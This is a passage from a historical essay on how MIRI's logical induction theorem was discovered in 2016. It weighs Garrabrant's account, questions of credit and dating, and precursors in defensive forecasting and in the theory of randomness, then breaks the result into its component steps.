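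Somebody still had to show that such prices exist, since gamblers react to today's prices, which in turn depend on what the gamblers do. Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office, and Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity, much as with reflective oracles. The same day, Garrabrant and Taylor showed how to make a market that no continuous gambler can exploit. They also verified that continuous gamblers are enough to ensure that a market passes the Benford test and has a coherent limit. Otherwise, their theorem might have been about a condition too weak to be useful. At this point, Garrabrant writes, "the meat of logical induction is done".

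His one-sentence version of the condition is looser than the criterion in the paper. It puts no limit on the gamblers' computing time, perhaps because the Benford test already had one, and it includes no rule for valuing unsettled bets. The group may have worked out these details that afternoon or over the next six months.

Garrabrant says they spent those months making the theory clean and didn't really have to improve the algorithm, since their first successful version had basically all the properties in the final paper. This remark is about the algorithm, not about what anyone had proved about it by the end of February. The finished paper runs to more than 120 pages, with separate groups of proofs on calibration, introspection and self-trust, and the history gives no dates for any of them. Self-trust is good evidence that the definition is a natural one if it turned up after the definition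 was fixed, and weaker evidence if the group adjusted the definition while watching which properties came out. Garrabrant's remark suggests the first possibility but doesn't establish it.

### How firm the date is

MIRI's public statements from 2016 suggest a different order of events. On 21 April, in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares announced the two April papers as perhaps the group's most significant results of the past year. He treated combining the two halves as an open problem, as *Inductive Coherence* does. This was two months after the date Garrabrant gives for solving it. In September, MIRI said that Garrabrant had developed logical induction to try to solve an open problem the group "spoke about six months ago". A reader of only these two posts would conclude that MIRI posed the problem in the spring and solved it over the summer.

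Most likely, MIRI was holding the result back while it decided whether to publish. If so, the April post accurately describes what the two papers left open but leaves out the rest. Alternatively, Garrabrant may have misremembered the month. His post had to be corrected once, after a reader commented that the linchpin discovery was "probably February 2016" and received the reply "fixed", though the mistake may just have been a typing error.

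An email that Soares published in September 2016 may refer to logical induction. In it, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, lists the MIRI results that people were going to review for Open Philanthropy. The last item is "Secret result", for two reviewers only. Logical induction would fit, but Beckstead doesn't say what the result is.

February is probably right, since it fits well with six months of cleaning up before a September release. An error of a month or two would hardly affect the question of who else might have found the theorem. The claim that the core proof took a single day matters more, because it suggests that the hard part was thinking of the condition, not proving anything about it. Garrabrant is the only source for that claim.

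### Credit, and the missing witnesses

MIRI wrote in its announcement that logical inductors were "born of Scott's attempts" to meet both demands at once. Critch called them "Garrabrant inductors" in his slides from that autumn. Garrabrant gives Taylor more credit, citing the suggestion about continuity, a share in the proof, and the lemma he had used in January.

The order of authors is a faint hint in the same direction. The published paper lists the four names after Garrabrant's alphabetically, but the reference list in Soares's September comments has a working version with Taylor second, ahead of Critch, Benson-Tilsen and Soares. This is weak evidence, since Soares cites the paper with Critch second elsewhere in the same comments.

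Critch and Benson-Tilsen, two of the five authors, don't appear in Garrabrant's history. Soares appears once, as one of the people Garrabrant and Demski met at MIRI in August 2014. Garrabrant says only that "we" did the work between February and September, but presumably all three did a good deal of it. Demski is not an author, although he was among the first to hear the idea and the paper says it uses his framework. The acknowledgements thank him and twelve others for comments and discussions. One of the twelve is Sam Eisenstat, whom the history doesn't mention either.

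Soares gives the closest thing to a second account, and it differs slightly from Garrabrant's. Soares writes that having *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays "in hand led us to" the result. In Garrabrant's version, the February insight combined the Benford test with limit coherence. Inductive coherence, the intermediate goal Garrabrant had set himself the previous July, plays no part in his account.

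The finished theory makes part of that intermediate goal look unnecessary. Inductive coherence implies that if a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, their probabilities tend to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a few lines from the statistical half of the theory, by treating the theorems as a sequence of claims that are true 100 per cent of the time. Soares may therefore have made the discovery sound more direct than it was. But months of work on inductive coherence kept Garrabrant thinking about both halves of the problem, and he may have needed that even if he didn't need the result.

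Taylor's testimony would be the most valuable, because by Garrabrant's account nobody else worked on the proof that day. But Taylor's comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, mention logical induction only in passing, for instance to say that it leaves free parameters in the limit. There is no known account of the discovery from Critch, Benson-Tilsen or Eisenstat, and no known dated account from Demski, though recorded talks or old comment threads may contain one.

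### What Garrabrant calls luck

Garrabrant uses the word "lucky" once, about meeting Demski, and by his account much followed from that meeting. They started the Los Angeles group in April 2014, and Garrabrant proposed the Benford test soon after they visited MIRI that August. Demski's prior then became one of the two methods Garrabrant wanted to combine. When they started the group, Garrabrant had not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb". Without Demski, he would probably have arrived at MIRI later, if at all.

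It is hard to say how much later the discovery would have come without the meeting. Demski had published his prior in 2012, and by August 2014 people at MIRI were already discussing logical uncertainty. Somebody determined to work on the problem could have found them by reading. The meeting may have saved Garrabrant a year or two, which would be less luck than if the discovery had depended on it.

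Another accident, which he doesn't call luck, led him to MIRI. His first algorithm for the Benford test was so ugly that he expected writing it up to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job to turn it into a paper. He became a contractor instead, and by February 2016 he had been working there full time for about two months. If the algorithm had been neater, he might have written it up at home and had the idea on his way to a different office, where Taylor didn't work.

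From MIRI's point of view, Taylor's presence was not an accident. She had written a 2015 paper on reflective oracles with Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, so she need not have come across the continuity argument by chance. But that paper was about foundations for game theory, and nobody had commissioned it to solve logical uncertainty. MIRI had someone who knew the right technique because it had employed the same few people on several odd problems.

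Soares turns this into a general explanation that doesn't involve luck. He writes that MIRI's most interesting results come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". The group looks for questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science, hoping that some deep problems aren't especially hard and only look unattractive to most researchers. His examples are logical induction, the use of reflective oracles and a theorem of logic in game theory, and the use of causal graphs in the philosophy of decisions.

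Garrabrant's luck and Soares's method both depend on the fact that hardly anyone was working on the problem. With so few people in the field, meeting a fellow enthusiast at a meetup was lucky, and it is less surprising that an answer with a one-day proof had not already been found. Soares, though, was replying to sceptical reviews commissioned by a potential funder, and every area of research he lists had yielded results. To judge the method, one would also need to know about the areas where MIRI looked and found nothing.

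### Where the gamblers came from

In the comments under Garrabrant's history, a reader asked how important Dutch-book theorems had been in suggesting that a market could solve the problem. The reader called this the most "non sequitur" part of the story, because a surprising insight was suddenly there. The reply was "I predict somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important."

It is unclear whether Garrabrant wrote that answer. "I predict" is an odd way to report one's own memory, so the answer may well be another reader's guess.

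The paper is better evidence, because Garrabrant co-wrote it. Garrabrant and colleagues call Dutch-book arguments a key inspiration for the criterion and say they also drew on Solomonoff's theory of prediction. They credit an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on why philosophers should care about how hard things are to compute, and connect it with their decision to consider only strategies that a polynomial-time machine can construct. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used similar market mechanisms in 2012 to design a learning algorithm that bets on events, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own results an extension of that idea.

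| Possible influence | In the 2016 paper | In Garrabrant's history |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book arguments | "Key inspiration" | Only in the comments |
| Solomonoff's theory of prediction | "Significant inspiration" | Only in a version using reflective oracles |
| Aaronson on the limits of computing | "Some inspiration" | Absent |
| Hacking's weaker Dutch book condition | Similar "in spirit" | Absent |
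| Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock's betting algorithm | "Heavy resemblance" | Absent |
| Demski's prior | "Whose framework we use" | One of the two methods to combine |
| Sleeping experts | Nothing in the reference list | Basis of the November 2015 algorithm |
| Reflective oracles | Nothing in the reference list | Model for Taylor's suggestion |

The two lists have little in common apart from Demski, surely in part because they serve different purposes. A section on related work places a theorem among published ideas, including ones the authors found afterwards, while a history is supposed to record what happened. The difference matters a lot for guessing whether another team would have found the theorem. A great many philosophers and computer scientists knew about Dutch books, Solomonoff and computational complexity in 2016, but far fewer can have known about both sleeping experts and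 reflective oracles while also caring about the digits of pi. The history is better evidence of what Garrabrant was thinking in February, because it ties ideas to particular people and months.

The gambler also seems less of a break from earlier work than it first appears. The hypotheses in Garrabrant's November algorithm could already abstain and, with a reflective oracle, see the overall probabilities. The February gambler likewise sees the prices and chooses when to bet. Unlike a hypothesis, though, the gambler can bet against the prices without having to predict anything. In the paper's own analysis, this is one of the ideas that make the framework work, since a trader can profit from inconsistent prices alone.

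A trader who does that is making a Dutch book, so Dutch-book arguments could well have supplied this step. They fit the gambler who bets on powers of 3 less well, because that gambler may lose any particular bet and comes out ahead only over many. That idea seems more likely to have come from the sleeping experts. If so, Dutch books were about as important as the anonymous reply suggests, but only for the half of the insight that concerns logic. This is a reconstruction from the documents, and Garrabrant hasn't confirmed it.

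He also doesn't say where he learned about prediction markets, or whether he was thinking of them at all. The paper claims only a resemblance to the work of Beygelzimer and her colleagues, which suggests that the connection was noticed afterwards, although related-work sections are unreliable evidence of how an idea arose. Many people around MIRI and LessWrong were interested in prediction markets, and he may have picked up the idea from them. No participant says so, however, and the same people also knew about Dutch books.

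The participants' terms are inconsistent. In Garrabrant's history, gamblers attack a market, and in the paper, stock traders do. Critch's slides instead describe what a rational gambler must do "to avoid exploitation", which makes the gambler the reasoner under attack.

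## What other researchers already had by early 2016

Mathematicians had been using gamblers to test probabilities for most of a century when Garrabrant thought of one on his way to work. In 1919 Richard von Mises tried to define a random sequence of coin tosses. He required that any selection of tosses picked out in advance by a rule have the same share of heads as the whole sequence. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that this definition is too weak. For any list of such rules, there is a sequence that meets the requirement for all of them, yet its share of heads never drops below one half, which would almost certainly not happen with a real coin. Ville proposed testing a sequence with a gambler who starts with a limited sum, can't go into debt, and bets on each toss at the stated odds. If the gambler's wealth grows without limit, the sequence isn't random at those odds.

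Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, and a gambler with one dollar stakes a tenth of their current wealth on heads at every toss. Each head multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, the gambler has about $3.4 million, which is strong evidence against the claim. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) explains why such winnings count as evidence. If the odds are right, the chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Ville proved a converse, that for any event with a probability below 1 in 1,000 at the stated odds, some strategy turns $1 into more than $1,000 whenever the event happens. Betting can therefore detect anything that another kind of statistical test could.

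The Benford test resembles von Mises's definition, with fast programs as the selection rules. Its error bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, the same law that Ville's sequence violates. In February 2016, Garrabrant replaced the selecting programs with a gambler, knowingly or not repeating the step Ville took in 1939.

Ville's gambler could use any strategy. Around 1970 Claus-Peter Schnorr restricted the gambler to strategies that a computer can carry out, and in the early 1990s Jack Lutz built a theory of strategies that run in polynomial time. So computer scientists already had the finite starting sum, the ban on unlimited winnings and the limit on computing time. But they used the gambler to judge a sequence of outcomes against fixed odds. In logical induction the outcomes are the truth values of arithmetic sentences, which nobody can change, and the reasoner has to adjust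 the odds until the gambler stops winning.

### Forecasts that leave the gambler nothing to gain

Statisticians approached the problem of adjusting the odds as a question of calibration. In 1985 Philip Dawid showed that for any fixed forecasting rule, there is a sequence of events on which its forecasts are badly calibrated. In this sequence, each day's event happens if the rule's forecast is below 50 per cent and doesn't happen otherwise.

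Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated on any sequence by randomizing, because the outcomes then can't depend on the exact forecast. A little randomness is enough, such as randomly rounding a forecast of 0.89 to either 0.85 or 0.90. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster found that a forecaster needs no randomness if the test of calibration is continuous, meaning that it treats forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 almost alike.

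Vovk, Takemura and Shafer turned this into a general method, which they called defensive forecasting. Their game has three players: Reality, Forecaster, and a gambler called Skeptic. Each round goes as follows:

1. Reality announces any background information.
2. Skeptic announces how many tickets he would buy at each possible price. A ticket pays a dollar if the event happens, and a negative number means selling.
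3. Forecaster announces a probability, which becomes the price.
4. Reality announces whether the event happens.

If Skeptic's order at price p is S(p), his capital changes by S(p) × (1 − p) when the event happens and by −S(p) × p when it doesn't. The only restriction on Skeptic is that S must be continuous. Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome and can choose adversarially. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Forecaster can still keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising.

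The proof takes three lines. If there is a price at which Skeptic would neither buy nor sell, Forecaster announces that price, and Skeptic's capital stays the same. If Skeptic buys at every price, Forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays a dollar each for tickets worth at most a dollar. If Skeptic sells at every price, Forecaster announces 0, so Skeptic gets nothing for tickets that may cost him money. These are the only cases, because the number of tickets Skeptic buys is a continuous function of the price, and a continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Vovk and colleagues call the result "very simple".

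For example, suppose Skeptic places orders for two gamblers. One thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent and orders 10 × (0.6 − p) tickets at price p. The other thinks it is 30 per cent and orders 5 × (0.3 − p). Together they order 7.5 − 15p tickets, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. At that price the first gambler buys one ticket and the second sells one. If it rains, the first gains 50 cents and the second loses 50 cents. If it stays dry, the reverse happens, so their combined wealth doesn't change in either case.

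Suppose two gamblers each start with a dollar and never go into debt. If Forecaster stops a single Skeptic who combines their bets from making money, neither gambler can ever own more than two dollars. The same method works for infinitely many gamblers, as long as their starting sums add up to a finite amount. Logical induction relies on similar accounting. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and look for prices that leave it almost no profit on that day's trades.

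### How good are the forecasts?

The quality of a defensive forecast depends entirely on the tests Skeptic applies. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a 2025 tutorial by Perdomo and Recht, illustrates this with a basketball player's free throws. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the share of successful throws, the forecaster can pass by predicting that each throw will go the same way as the last one. After 100 throws, the average forecast differs from the share of successful throws by at most 0.01, but every forecast was 0 or 1 and no sensible person would want them.

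A more demanding Skeptic tests for calibration. In the version that Vovk and colleagues tried on a computer, Skeptic's order at a given price is a weighted sum of Forecaster's past errors, with most of the weight on forecasts close to that price. Suppose it rained on 40 of the 100 days with forecasts near 30 per cent, and on 45 of the 100 days with forecasts near 50 per cent. Skeptic would buy at 30 cents, where the forecasts have been too low, and sell at 50 cents, where they have been too high. Forecaster announces a price in between at which the order is zero.

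On 1,000 random bits, this method gave almost the same forecasts as Laplace's rule, whose forecast is roughly the share of ones so far. Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The share of ones fell only to about 25 per cent by the end of the zeros, while the defensive forecasts dropped fairly quickly. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose again but paused for a while around 50 per cent.

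A defensive forecaster needs somebody to choose a good Skeptic. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided that choice by admitting every polynomial-time trader at once. This let them derive calibration, limit coherence and the Benford test from one condition, whereas a forecasting theorist would have written a separate Skeptic for each.

### Dawid's sequence and the liar sentence

Continuity also resolves the problem posed by Dawid's sequence. When Vovk and colleagues applied their calibration method to it, they found that the forecasts must converge to 50 per cent. The event still happens whenever the forecast is slightly below 50 per cent, and not otherwise. The forecasts are therefore not calibrated in the strict sense, but someone who reads them with limited precision could not detect this.

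The same sequence appears in logical induction with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, so it behaves like Dawid's event. If traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when the traders are continuous, the price converges to 50 cents. They say continuity protects logical inductors from the classic paradoxes of self-reference, and suspect that it is a general-purpose method for reasoners with limited powers of deduction. Vovk and colleagues had published the same solution for forecasters eleven years earlier.

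Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions*, the text of a 2006 lecture, traces a version of the central idea back to a footnote that Leonid Levin published in 1976. Levin considered tests that score each outcome against a probability distribution, where the average score under that distribution is at most 1. A high score is a reason to reject the distribution. He proved that for any such test (with a weak continuity condition), some distribution scores at most 1 on every outcome, so no observation could count against it.

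In Vovk's proof, an opponent chooses a distribution, draws outcomes from it, and tries to get a high average score. If this distribution matches the forecaster's, the average is at most 1. A minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of moves in a game doesn't matter, then shows that the forecaster has a distribution that keeps every opponent's average at or below 1. This amounts to one round of the 2005 theorem when there is a single yes-or-no event, the score is one dollar plus Skeptic's gain, and Skeptic can lose at most a dollar.

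Levin's outcomes were infinite sequences of zeros and ones. A logician could have read such a sequence as the truth values of all the sentences of arithmetic, and so obtained a distribution over them that passes a given test. That would have been very close in spirit to logical induction. But it would have described one finished set of beliefs rather than beliefs that improve as theorems arrive, and Levin's ideal forecasts are not computable. Vovk reports that, in a wide class of forecasting games, computable forecasts exist for any single computable law of probability.

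### What defensive forecasting lacked

| | Defensive forecasting (2005) | Logical induction (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a probability | One yes-or-no event per round | Every sentence of a formal language, again every day |
| When the answer comes | Right after the forecast | After any delay, or never |
| Value of unsettled bets | No bet stays unsettled | Judged in every open world |
| Relations between events | Not part of the game | Logical, and revealed by deduction over time |
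| Opponent | One continuous strategy, possibly a mixture | Every continuous polynomial-time trader |
| Guarantee | Skeptic's capital never rises | No trader has unlimited possible gains with limited possible losses |
| Finding the price | Solve one equation in one unknown | Solve for many prices at once |

Some of these differences were already shrinking in 2005, when Vovk's *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* noted an extension of the theorem to games more general than yes-or-no forecasting. The method involved mixing strategies from the start, and anyone who knew Lutz's work could have proposed mixing all the polynomial-time ones.

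The delay in settling bets matters much more. In Vovk's game, everybody knows Skeptic's capital at the end of each round, so it is easy to stop him going into debt. Arithmetic has sentences that nobody can ever settle, so under Vovk's rules a trader who bought two of them because at least one had to be true would never collect anything. Valuing the trader's holdings in every world not yet ruled out solves this, but nothing in the 2005 paper suggests it.

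A related gap is that the 2005 theorem does not cover logical relations between statements. Forecaster sets one price per round, so Skeptic has no way to profit from two prices that contradict each other. If Garrabrant had known the theorem in full, he would have had most of a proof that suitable prices exist and a method for the statistical half of his problem, but he would still have had to solve the logical half.

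(The older theory is better in some respects. Perdomo and Recht show that a defensive forecaster's total error on a smooth measure of calibration is at most about 1.4 times the square root of the number of rounds, and that each forecast takes little time to compute. For logical inductors there are no computable bounds on how long the errors take to shrink.)

### A market that learns

The market framing also had a precedent, which Garrabrant and colleagues do cite. In 2012 Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock studied a prediction market whose participants all follow the Kelly rule, a way of choosing stakes that maximizes long-run growth of wealth. They found that the market price is the average of the participants' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

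Suppose one bettor has $60 and believes an event has an 80 per cent chance, and another has $40 and believes 30 per cent. The price is 60 cents. If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with $80 and the second with $20. Bayes' theorem would give the same weights to two hypotheses that started at 60 and 40 per cent. The market therefore comes to give more weight to participants who forecast well, and its forecasts are never much worse overall than those of the best participant.

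A Kelly bettor who agrees with the price doesn't bet. Garrabrant's algorithm from November 2015 used the same trick, letting a hypothesis abstain by copying the overall probability. But Beygelzimer and her co-authors gave each participant a belief about the event and settled every round before the next. Their bettors couldn't be useful without predicting something, whereas a trader in logical induction can just point out a contradiction.

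### The philosophers and logicians

The people who cared about logical uncertainty mostly had the opposite problem, in that they understood the question clearly but lacked a workable technique. Both halves of Garrabrant's problem appeared in a single issue of *Philosophy of Science* around October 1967, but it was 49 years before anyone combined them as he did. Leonard Savage's paper, which the group credits as the source of the requirement about statistical patterns, ends on page 310, and Hacking's paper on weakening the Dutch book begins on the next page.

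Hacking wanted a standard that an ordinary person could meet, so he weakened the Dutch book condition to match his rule that an implication counts only once someone has worked it out. The philosopher Ellery Eells found flaws in the proposal in 1990 but, like Hacking, called for one that a limited reasoner could satisfy.

Hacking in effect limited what the bookmaker may know, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookmaker's computing time, so their bookmaker can exploit patterns nobody has proved. In 1967 the idea that a practical algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time was only a couple of years old, so Hacking had little chance of making the same choice. The idea was well known by 1990, when Eells wrote, so he and his readers could have made it.

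Haim Gaifman, one of the founders of the field, defined in 1964 what it means to assign probabilities coherently to logical sentences, and the 2016 theory still uses his definition. He also proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim after seeing all of its instances. His 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources sketches a way to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements. He was then working on nearly the same question that MIRI answered twelve years later, though his approach did not involve learning from bets.

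In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three co-authors defined probabilities for the sentences of a very expressive logic. These probabilities are coherent, avoid certainty without proof, and meet Gaifman's second requirement, that they generalize from instances, but no program can even approximate them. The same year, Will Sawin and Demski showed that the problem extends beyond this construction. They proved, roughly, that a computable method which comes to believe every true claim of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture will disbelieve some true claims of the same type as the twin prime conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about every even number, while the twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

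That theorem was useful to Garrabrant's group because it showed them which requirement to give up. Hutter may also have been the outsider best placed to find logical induction. He is known for a theory of ideal agents built on Solomonoff's method of prediction, so he knew the mathematics of learning from sequences, and he had also worked on assigning probabilities to sentences. In that work, though, he sought a perfect final set of beliefs rather than good guesses along the way.

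Paul Christiano's 2014 technical report for MIRI proposed a tractable algorithm that relaxes the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, and that can still learn from evidence. But his method, like Hacking's, doesn't explain how to make good guesses before there is a proof.

### Kosoy's parallel work

Vanessa Kosoy's work was the closest in time to logical induction. She posted it on the same forum as Garrabrant, and in August 2016, about a month before the logical induction paper came out, she and Alexander Appel published a theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators. In this theory, a problem generator draws hard questions at random, and an estimator has polynomial time to assign a probability to each answer. The estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error.

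Equivalently, an optimal estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with anything a fast program can compute. If a fast program could pick out questions on which the estimates were systematically too low, raising them there would make them more accurate. In betting terms, no fast strategy has an edge, and in this respect Kosoy's condition resembles both the Benford test and logical induction.

Kosoy's theory belongs to average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs, and it assumes that questions are drawn from a probability distribution. It doesn't describe a reasoner who assigns probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic, including those that nobody can settle, and revises them as theorems are proved. Her work is the strongest evidence that somebody else might have reached a similar result in 2016, but it is weaker evidence of independent discovery. She was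 part of the small community around MIRI, and Garrabrant and colleagues thank her and Appel for comments and discussions.

Within a year of the theorem's appearance, Kosoy connected it with the forecasting literature. Her *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) generalizes logical induction to forecasting sequences and acknowledges that earlier work investigated "similar ideas" under the name of defensive forecasting. She proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all, meaning that no gambler in the collection can make an infinite profit with a finite budget. She says the main difference from defensive forecasting is that her forecaster gives probabilities for the entire infinite future, whereas Vovk and colleagues forecast a single coming event.

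This shows how well the two theories fit together, but Kosoy had both to work from, so it doesn't show that someone with only one could have connected them just as fast.

### What the group cited

Even the fifth version of *Logical Induction* cites none of the forecasting theorists Ville, Vovk, Shafer, Foster, Vohra and Kakade, though it does cite Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock. Its reference list has well over a hundred entries, including books on fuzzy logic and on logics that tolerate contradictions, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission.

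In the shorter version of 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues cut the reference list to 53 entries and also stopped citing Beygelzimer's group. Lack of space could explain the cuts, but they also added three papers on how limited reasoners update their beliefs, none of which they had cited in 2016. They evidently looked for related work again, at least in epistemic logic, but still didn't mention defensive forecasting, either because they didn't come across it or because they didn't think it worth including. Kosoy, whom they thank in both versions, had pointed out the connection by May of that year.

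The simplest explanation is that they rediscovered the device. Garrabrant traces the continuity argument to Taylor, who took it from reflective oracles, so it has a documented source outside forecasting. They also use different terms, describing a market and its traders where Vovk has a Forecaster and a Skeptic. If they had known in February 2016 that someone had already proved a small version of their existence theorem, they would have had good reason to say so, if only to reassure sceptical reviewers.

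Missing citations are also common among people who rediscover this device. Vovk and colleagues do not cite Levin in their 2005 paper, but a year later Vovk calls Levin's lemma "fundamental", so presumably they had learned of it in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues also overlooked a paper in their own field, Gaifman's from 2004, which has arithmetical probabilities in its title, even though they cite Gaifman for other work.

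There is some evidence of indirect knowledge, however. The group cited Vovk elsewhere on combining advisers, so they knew of at least one inventor of defensive forecasting. More importantly, they had read about randomness. In their paper on unbounded delays, Garrabrant and colleagues refer readers to the textbook by Rod Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt, which presents betting strategies as one of the standard ways to define randomness. Under that definition, a sequence is random if no strategy of a given kind can turn a finite stake into unlimited wealth, which is almost the same as Garrabrant's condition in February.

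The resemblance is close enough that influence seems more likely than coincidence. Most likely, the idea of the gambler came from the theory of randomness, either directly or through half-remembered reading, and the method of choosing prices to frustrate the gambler was rediscovered independently. This would also explain the gambler who bets on powers of 3, though that idea could have come from work on sleeping experts, or from both. All of this is inference, since Garrabrant mentions neither Ville nor Schnorr in his history.

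### Was anybody else close?

In 2024 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave logical induction as an example of a discovery that might otherwise not have been made for a long time. As far as he could judge, nobody else was close before Garrabrant. He still listed Shafer and Vovk's financial interpretation of probability, which is part of the betting tradition, among the relevant earlier work. By contrast, a commenter on an online introduction to logical induction wanted it to mention defensive forecasting as a historical precursor.

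Both can be right, because earlier researchers can develop similar mathematics without pursuing the same result. The comment is correct about the mathematics. Levin in 1976, Foster and Vohra in 1998, Kakade and Foster in 2004, and Vovk and colleagues in 2005 all found ways to choose probabilities that pass a given kind of test whatever happens. Garrabrant and Taylor were at least the fifth group to do something similar, so that step probably didn't depend on anyone in particular.

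Gietelink Oldenziel is more convincing about the theorem as a whole. The forecasting theorists discussed here weren't trying to assign probabilities to unproved sentences, and no logicians outside MIRI's circle were choosing prices to defeat gamblers. Apart from the rule for unsettled bets, everything the proof needed was in print by 2005, but nobody found the theorem for another eleven years. If a technique alone made a discovery imminent, somebody should have made this one around 2008.

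He also recalls that when he first heard of the result, he thought it could not be true in any non-trivial sense, because he expected self-reference to rule out any natural, computable way of assigning probabilities to all logical statements. Other people with some training in logic may have had the same reaction and never tried. A forecasting theorist would have been less discouraged, having seen continuity used to overcome the problem of Dawid's sequence, but the motive for wanting the theorem was in a different field.

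His judgement is limited evidence, because he was giving an opinion in a discussion and not reporting a search of the literature. Kosoy is the obvious reason to doubt it. She had a condition about fast programs, was interested in logical uncertainty and, by 2017, knew about defensive forecasting. If Garrabrant had dropped the problem in January 2016, she is the first person to consider as someone who might have solved it instead. But she belonged to the same community, so her example is stronger evidence that Garrabrant was replaceable than that MIRI's circle was.

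The fields remained separate after the theorem was published. Perdomo and Recht wrote their tutorial in 2025 to revive what they call "powerful and underappreciated techniques", twenty years after Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced them. They connect defensive forecasting with game theory, machine learning and the theory of fair bets, and remark that Vovk has essentially shown how to turn any theorem about fair bets into a forecasting algorithm. Their reference list contains nothing on logical induction. One tutorial can't show what a whole field knows, but Perdomo and Recht were looking for uses of exactly this method. MIRI had published one of the most ambitious uses nine years earlier, and they either hadn't heard of it or didn't think it was related.

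## Which steps of the result a different team might have missed

A team that started from the forecasting literature would have had some parts of logical induction ready-made and would have had to invent the rest. A team of logicians would have had different gaps. To see where each might have gone wrong, it helps to divide the result into five steps:

1. Make inexploitability the only requirement.
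2. Let the experts trade against prices they can see, instead of making predictions.
3. Require every trade to vary continuously with the prices.
4. Value holdings in every world that is still open.
5. List all the efficient traders, limit their losses, and merge them into one.

In the "Analysis" section of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues speculate about why the framework works and pick out three ideas. Two are steps 2 and 3. The third is to merge Solomonoff's way of predicting, which combines many experts, with Gaifman's probabilities for every sentence of a language. They find it "perhaps remarkable" that the merger works. The deductive process only supplies statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", and the algorithm forms accurate beliefs about arithmetic from those alone. Step 4 isn't on their list, although the theorem would be much weaker without it.

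### A single requirement

Step 1 replaces a list of separate requirements with a search for traders that would exploit any market lacking one of them.

A trader can exploit a market whose prices don't become coherent in the limit. If arithmetic proves a sentence but its price settles at 90 cents, the trader waits until the deductive process has released the theorem and the price stays close to 90 cents, then buys one share a day. Each share is worth a dollar in every world consistent with what the process has released, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day forever. If the prices of related sentences don't add up, the trader buys the cheap side and sells the expensive one.

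No trader can determine when a price has settled for good, because a price that has been still for a thousand days may move on the next. But under the criterion, no efficient trader can exploit the market, even by luck. If the price stays near 90 cents from day 4,000 on, one of the infinitely many traders is programmed to start on day 4,000, and that trader exploits the market. The criterion is therefore much stronger than a rule against traders that somebody could identify in advance.

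The trader that profits from wrong frequencies also relies on a number in its program. Suppose the market keeps pricing claims that a huge power of 3 begins with a 1 at 25 cents, when the true frequency is 0.301. The trader in the proof would buy a whole share at 25.1 cents or less, nothing at 27.6 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. At 25 cents it gains about 5 cents a share on average.

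The trader has only polynomial time to check whether the deductive process has settled the claims it bought shares in earlier, so it treats any claim it can't quickly confirm as settled as open. It never holds more than one share in total across open claims. If it bought a share every day, its open claims would accumulate faster than the process settled them. Its losses would then grow without limit in the world where all of those claims are false, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

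Without step 1, Garrabrant had two algorithms and no principle for combining them. His earlier failures gave him a reason to look for a common requirement but didn't suggest this one. Hacking, Eells and the theorists of randomness had the necessary ideas, but none of them was trying to meet both of Garrabrant's aims.

Another team could have used a measure of error instead of money. Suppose a sentence has probability 0.3 and its negation 0.5. Changing these to 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the total squared error from 0.74 to 0.72 if the sentence is true, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it is false. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whichever sentences are true. Moving from 0.25 to 0.301 on the powers of 3 also lowers the average squared error. A team could therefore have required that no fast rule for revising the probabilities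 can reduce their total error without limit. Someone would have had to work out the details, but Kosoy was already judging estimators by squared error.

The greater danger was that a team would never look for a requirement of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what form an algorithm for reasoning under logical uncertainty should take, and a good team could have spent years on another approach without asking whether a gambler could profit. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked in the opposite direction, using logic to deduce facts about unknown probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence have designed programs that decide what to think about next. Others built Markov logic networks, which have a variable for every way of filling in each formula. To reason about a computer program, such a network would need a node for every intermediate state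 of the program on every input, which would make it hardly easier to use than running the program.

### Experts that don't have to predict

Most methods of combining experts form an overall prediction by averaging the experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts with good records. In logical induction, the experts see the overall prediction, in the form of prices, and profit by finding faults in it.

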